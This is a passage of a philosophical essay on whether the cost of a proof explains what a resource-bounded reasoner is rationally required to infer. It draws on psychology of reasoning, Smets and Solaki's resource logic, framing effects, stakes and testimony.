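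Feasibility also depends on memory. Someone believes that her landlord will be angry if she plays the trumpet, and she also believes that she is playing it. If she has both beliefs in mind, it would be very strange for her not to conclude that he will be angry. If she has not thought about the landlord all day, the inference is harder for her and missing it is less of a fault. The proof is a single use of modus ponens in both cases. The argument's second premise is false if "cost" means only the length of the proof, because that length leaves out the work of bringing the two beliefs to mind together.

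### What people find hard

Psychologists have tested whether the number of steps in an inference predicts how hard people find it. In 1984, Martin Braine, Brian Reiser and Barbara Rumain asked people to rate the difficulty of simple problems about letters on an imaginary blackboard. They predicted the ratings from the number and kind of steps each problem would take in a proposed set of mental rules. In a 1983 study, Lance Rips asked people whether the conclusions of various arguments had to be true. In his model, each rule has some probability of being available to a person when she needs it. If an argument needs three different rules, each available with probability 0.9, the chance of having all three is about 0.73. An argument that needs only one rule can be harder if that rule is available only half the time.

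The predictions fitted people's answers well in both studies. But Rips estimated the probabilities from the same answers that his model was supposed to explain, which makes the good fit less impressive. The results are evidence that difficulty depends on which steps a proof needs.

Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by imagining the possibilities that the premises allow, and that inferences become harder as the number of possibilities grows. Counting possibilities can rank inferences differently from counting steps. Nora's chain of conditionals takes three steps, but she can picture it as one situation in which the train is not running, Ann is absent and the vote moves. The inference from "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r" to r is a single step in Braine's theory, but the reasoner may have to consider p alone, q alone and both together. If Johnson-Laird is right, the depth-bounded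 logics, which count splits into cases, may match human difficulty better than a count of steps does.

Solaki, in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, says researchers on both sides agree that modus tollens is harder than modus ponens. Her example is Peter Wason's selection task, which people are notoriously bad at. Four cards show 3, 8, red and brown, and each has a number on one side and a colour on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the claim that any card with an even number has red on its other side. The right cards are the 8, by modus ponens, and the brown one, by modus tollens.

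In *The effort of reasoning*, Smets and Solaki build such differences into a logic. Each rule requires a certain amount of each resource, such as time or memory, and the agent has a limited capacity for each. She can apply a rule only if she recognises that it preserves truth and has enough capacity left for every resource. Applying the rule reduces her capacity by the amounts it requires.

A version with one resource shows how this differs from counting steps. Suppose modus ponens takes 2 units of time, modus tollens takes 7, and the agent has 8.

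| What the agent does | Cost | Time left | Can she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens three times, as in Nora's case | 6 | 2 | yes |
| Modus tollens once | 7 | 1 | yes |
| Modus ponens for the 8, then modus tollens for the brown card | 9 | – | only the first step |
| Modus tollens for the brown card, then modus ponens for the 8 | 9 | – | only the first step |

Three uses of modus ponens take less effort than one of modus tollens. The order in which the reasoner works also matters, because it determines which card she has understood when her time runs out.

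Smets and Solaki apply their logic to a puzzle about two children with muddy foreheads, each of whom can see only the other's. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are muddy. Both say no. Each should now realise that she is muddy, because otherwise the other child would have seen a clean forehead and answered yes. In Smets and Solaki's version, applying the first inference rule takes a child so long that she has no time left to apply the next.

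Smets and Solaki leave it to experiments to determine how much time and memory each step uses in these logics, and how longer formulas affect those amounts. Their treatment of memory also seems too simple, since they subtract the memory a step uses in the same way as the time. A reasoner can free memory by writing down an intermediate result, but she cannot get her time back.

An inference can also be easy by every measure and still fail to influence people. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to the other, which was a gamble. When they described it to a different group as letting 400 people die, only 22 per cent did. If "200" means exactly 200, one subtraction shows that the two descriptions are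 equivalent. The result counts against using proof cost to predict what people will do, but not against using it to judge what they ought to do, since someone who saw both descriptions and chose differently each time would have no excuse.

### Where to set the budget

Daniel Dennett asked what could justify any standard of rationality short of perfection, whether "for earthlings, or for ten-year-old girls". Cherniak answers that the standard depends on facts about the subject's psychology, such as how her memory works and which inferences she finds hard. Solaki makes a similar point about her own logic, in which the agent stops reasoning when she runs out of capacity rather than after an arbitrary number of steps.

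This is a complete answer for an artificial agent with a fixed capacity. Psychology shows that people become less likely to succeed as inferences get harder, but not where failure stops being a fault. Jago would say that the boundary is indeterminate. Cherniak thinks that this kind of vagueness is often useful. We can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair without knowing exactly how much weight it can bear. Similarly, we can fault Nora for missing a three-step inference and excuse number theorists for missing one that takes thousands of steps, without knowing where the boundary between them lies. Even if the boundary is vague, proof cost can still correlate with what we can expect of a reasoner and be evidence of it. Proof cost could also explain why some oversights are worse than others without explaining a sharp cut-off.

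A harder problem is that how much work a person should do depends on what is at stake. Suppose Nora thinks that ten minutes' work has a 60 per cent chance of settling whether the vote will move. If the answer could only save her a £10 ticket, the work is worth £6 to her, and she may have something better to do. If it could save the committee £10,000, the work is worth £6,000. In general, it is worth looking for a proof when

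chance of success × value of the answer > cost of looking.

The proof and Nora's abilities are the same in both cases, so her budget cannot depend on her abilities alone. Cherniak accepts this, since he requires only useful inferences. He adds that anyone with limited time would be irrational even to try to make every useful inference, because some of that time would be better spent on other things.

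A defender can let the budget rise with the stakes, but then proof cost explains what Nora should do only together with the value of the answer. One could object that whether to spend ten minutes on a question is a practical matter, not a matter of rational belief. Dogramaci's theory can accommodate this because he allows that the "ought" in "ought to be interested" may be practical. Practical reasons can require Nora to think about the vote, and his norms for credences then apply to whatever this thinking puts her in a position to know.

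### Not knowing the cost in advance

Nora has to estimate her chance of success and how much effort the search will take before she has found a proof. Since there is no computable limit on proof length in first-order logic, she has no general method for finding out how hard a search might be. If she reasons about whether each inference is worth making, she also has to decide whether that reasoning is worth doing, and so on without end. Cherniak avoids this regress by supposing that people mostly choose what to infer through unconscious mechanisms, learned or inherited, that involve no reasoning.

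One reply is that a requirement can apply to someone who does not know that it does. A person may be at fault for missing an easy inference even if she never estimated how easy it was. This is plausible for Nora, who only had to think for a minute, and less plausible when the proof is short but hard to find.

Suppose two problems look equally difficult, but one has a five-line proof that depends on an unusual trick, while the shortest proof of the other has 10,000 lines. A competent student spends an hour on each, using sensible methods, and solves neither. She does not seem any more at fault for missing the five-line proof. The difference in length does not affect what we could expect of her, because she had no way to use it. The existence of a five-line proof may still be some evidence that she should have found it, since short proofs are often easy to find, but it no longer counts as evidence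 once we know how she searched. A measure of search effort does better here than a measure of proof length, provided that it measures the effort required by methods she could reasonably have been expected to try.

### Whose abilities count

A budget based on the reasoner's own rules, like Bjerring and Skipper's R, excuses people who reason badly. Smets and Solaki's logic has the same problem as a standard of rationality, because its agents cannot apply modus ponens unless they recognise it as truth-preserving.

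Perhaps a reasoner who lacks a rule ought to learn it. Solaki's logic includes operations for learning and forgetting rules, and she suggests that some people may have to learn modus tollens before they can use it. Learning a rule in this logic uses none of the agent's capacity, so a realistic version would also have to count the time learning takes against that capacity. A person would then have no excuse for ignoring a rule she could learn in a minute, but she would still be excused if she could not learn it.

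The alternative is to measure cost by the rules and abilities of a typical adult. This no longer excuses people who reason unusually badly, but it conflicts with the first premise, that rationality requires nothing beyond an agent's *own* resources, because a typical adult can make inferences that some people cannot. So no single way of measuring cost can both preserve the argument's reason for excusing people and set a standard that applies to everyone.

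Smithies's two senses of "ought" suggest a solution. We can assess someone's reasoning by a common standard, as we do when we call a Capgras patient's belief irrational, but consider her own abilities when deciding whether to blame her. Skovgaard-Olsen's *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments* draws on a related distinction from Robert Brandom. A person's acknowledged commitments are those she accepts as her own, and her consequential commitments are those that follow from them, whether or not she realises it. Someone who accepts the premises of a modus ponens is committed to its conclusion even if she cannot work it out, and other people may hold her to it. Proof cost affects only how soon we can expect her to acknowledge the conclusion, not whether she is committed to it.

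### Learning the answer from someone else

A reasoner may not need to find a proof to recognise an entailment. Suppose a proof of a million steps connected Nora's four statements to the March vote, and a reliable computer had checked it. If a colleague she trusts told her the result, she could no longer cite the proof's length to justify her conflicting credences. This is a counterexample to Dogramaci's assumption that nobody can know a remote consequence without a proof.

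His norm can survive without this assumption, because it depends on what a person is in a position to know, however she comes to know it. The argument about proof cost needs more revision. It should consider the easiest way for Nora to learn of the entailment, which might be to prove it, ask someone or use a computer. The difficulty of finding a proof is only an upper limit on how hard this is, so it is a good excuse only if she had no easier way to find out. A defender can avoid the objection by limiting the proposal to what Nora should work out for herself, but her credences should reflect everything she has good reason to believe.

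Testimony can also affect easy inferences. If several expert logicians told Nora that her three steps contained a mistake, she might reasonably hesitate, at least until she had checked them again. A low proof cost would not then be enough to put her at fault.

### What cost can explain

We can test whether proof cost explains what we can expect of Nora by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Suppose that the chain from the night train to the March vote had a thousand conditionals instead of three, scattered through a long report that she had read. She would have just as much interest in the answer, but we could much more easily excuse her for missing it. So in this case proof cost affects what we can expect of her and doesn't merely correlate with it.

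The length of the proof excuses her only because it makes the answer harder for her to reach. If her colleague told her the answer, the thousand steps would no longer excuse her. Similarly, distance excuses a late guest only if it made the journey long, so 200 miles is a poor excuse if there was a fast train.

There may also be no general rule linking proof cost to what a person can infer. Schwarz would like a model of belief in which some information is not instantly accessible, ideally without assumptions about how the agent's mind works. But he warns that the relevant facts may have no simple, systematic description in terms of beliefs and credences. The trumpet player's failure to think of her landlord depends on how her memory works, and could not be predicted from any feature of the proof. If such cases are common, proof cost can be useful evidence of what someone should recognise,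 but a full explanation would need details of their psychology.

Even where proof cost explains something, it explains excuses better than requirements. A neighbour who has accepted an invitation for eight o'clock ought to arrive at eight because he accepted. Living next door only means that he cannot blame the journey if he is late. Similarly, Nora ought to bring her credences into line because her four statements entail that the vote will move and she has reason to care whether it does. The short proof means she cannot say the connection was too hard to see, but it gives her no further reason to adjust her credences.

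Smithies and Dogramaci disagree about omniscience, but both could accept this, because neither treats the ease of an inference as a reason to make it.
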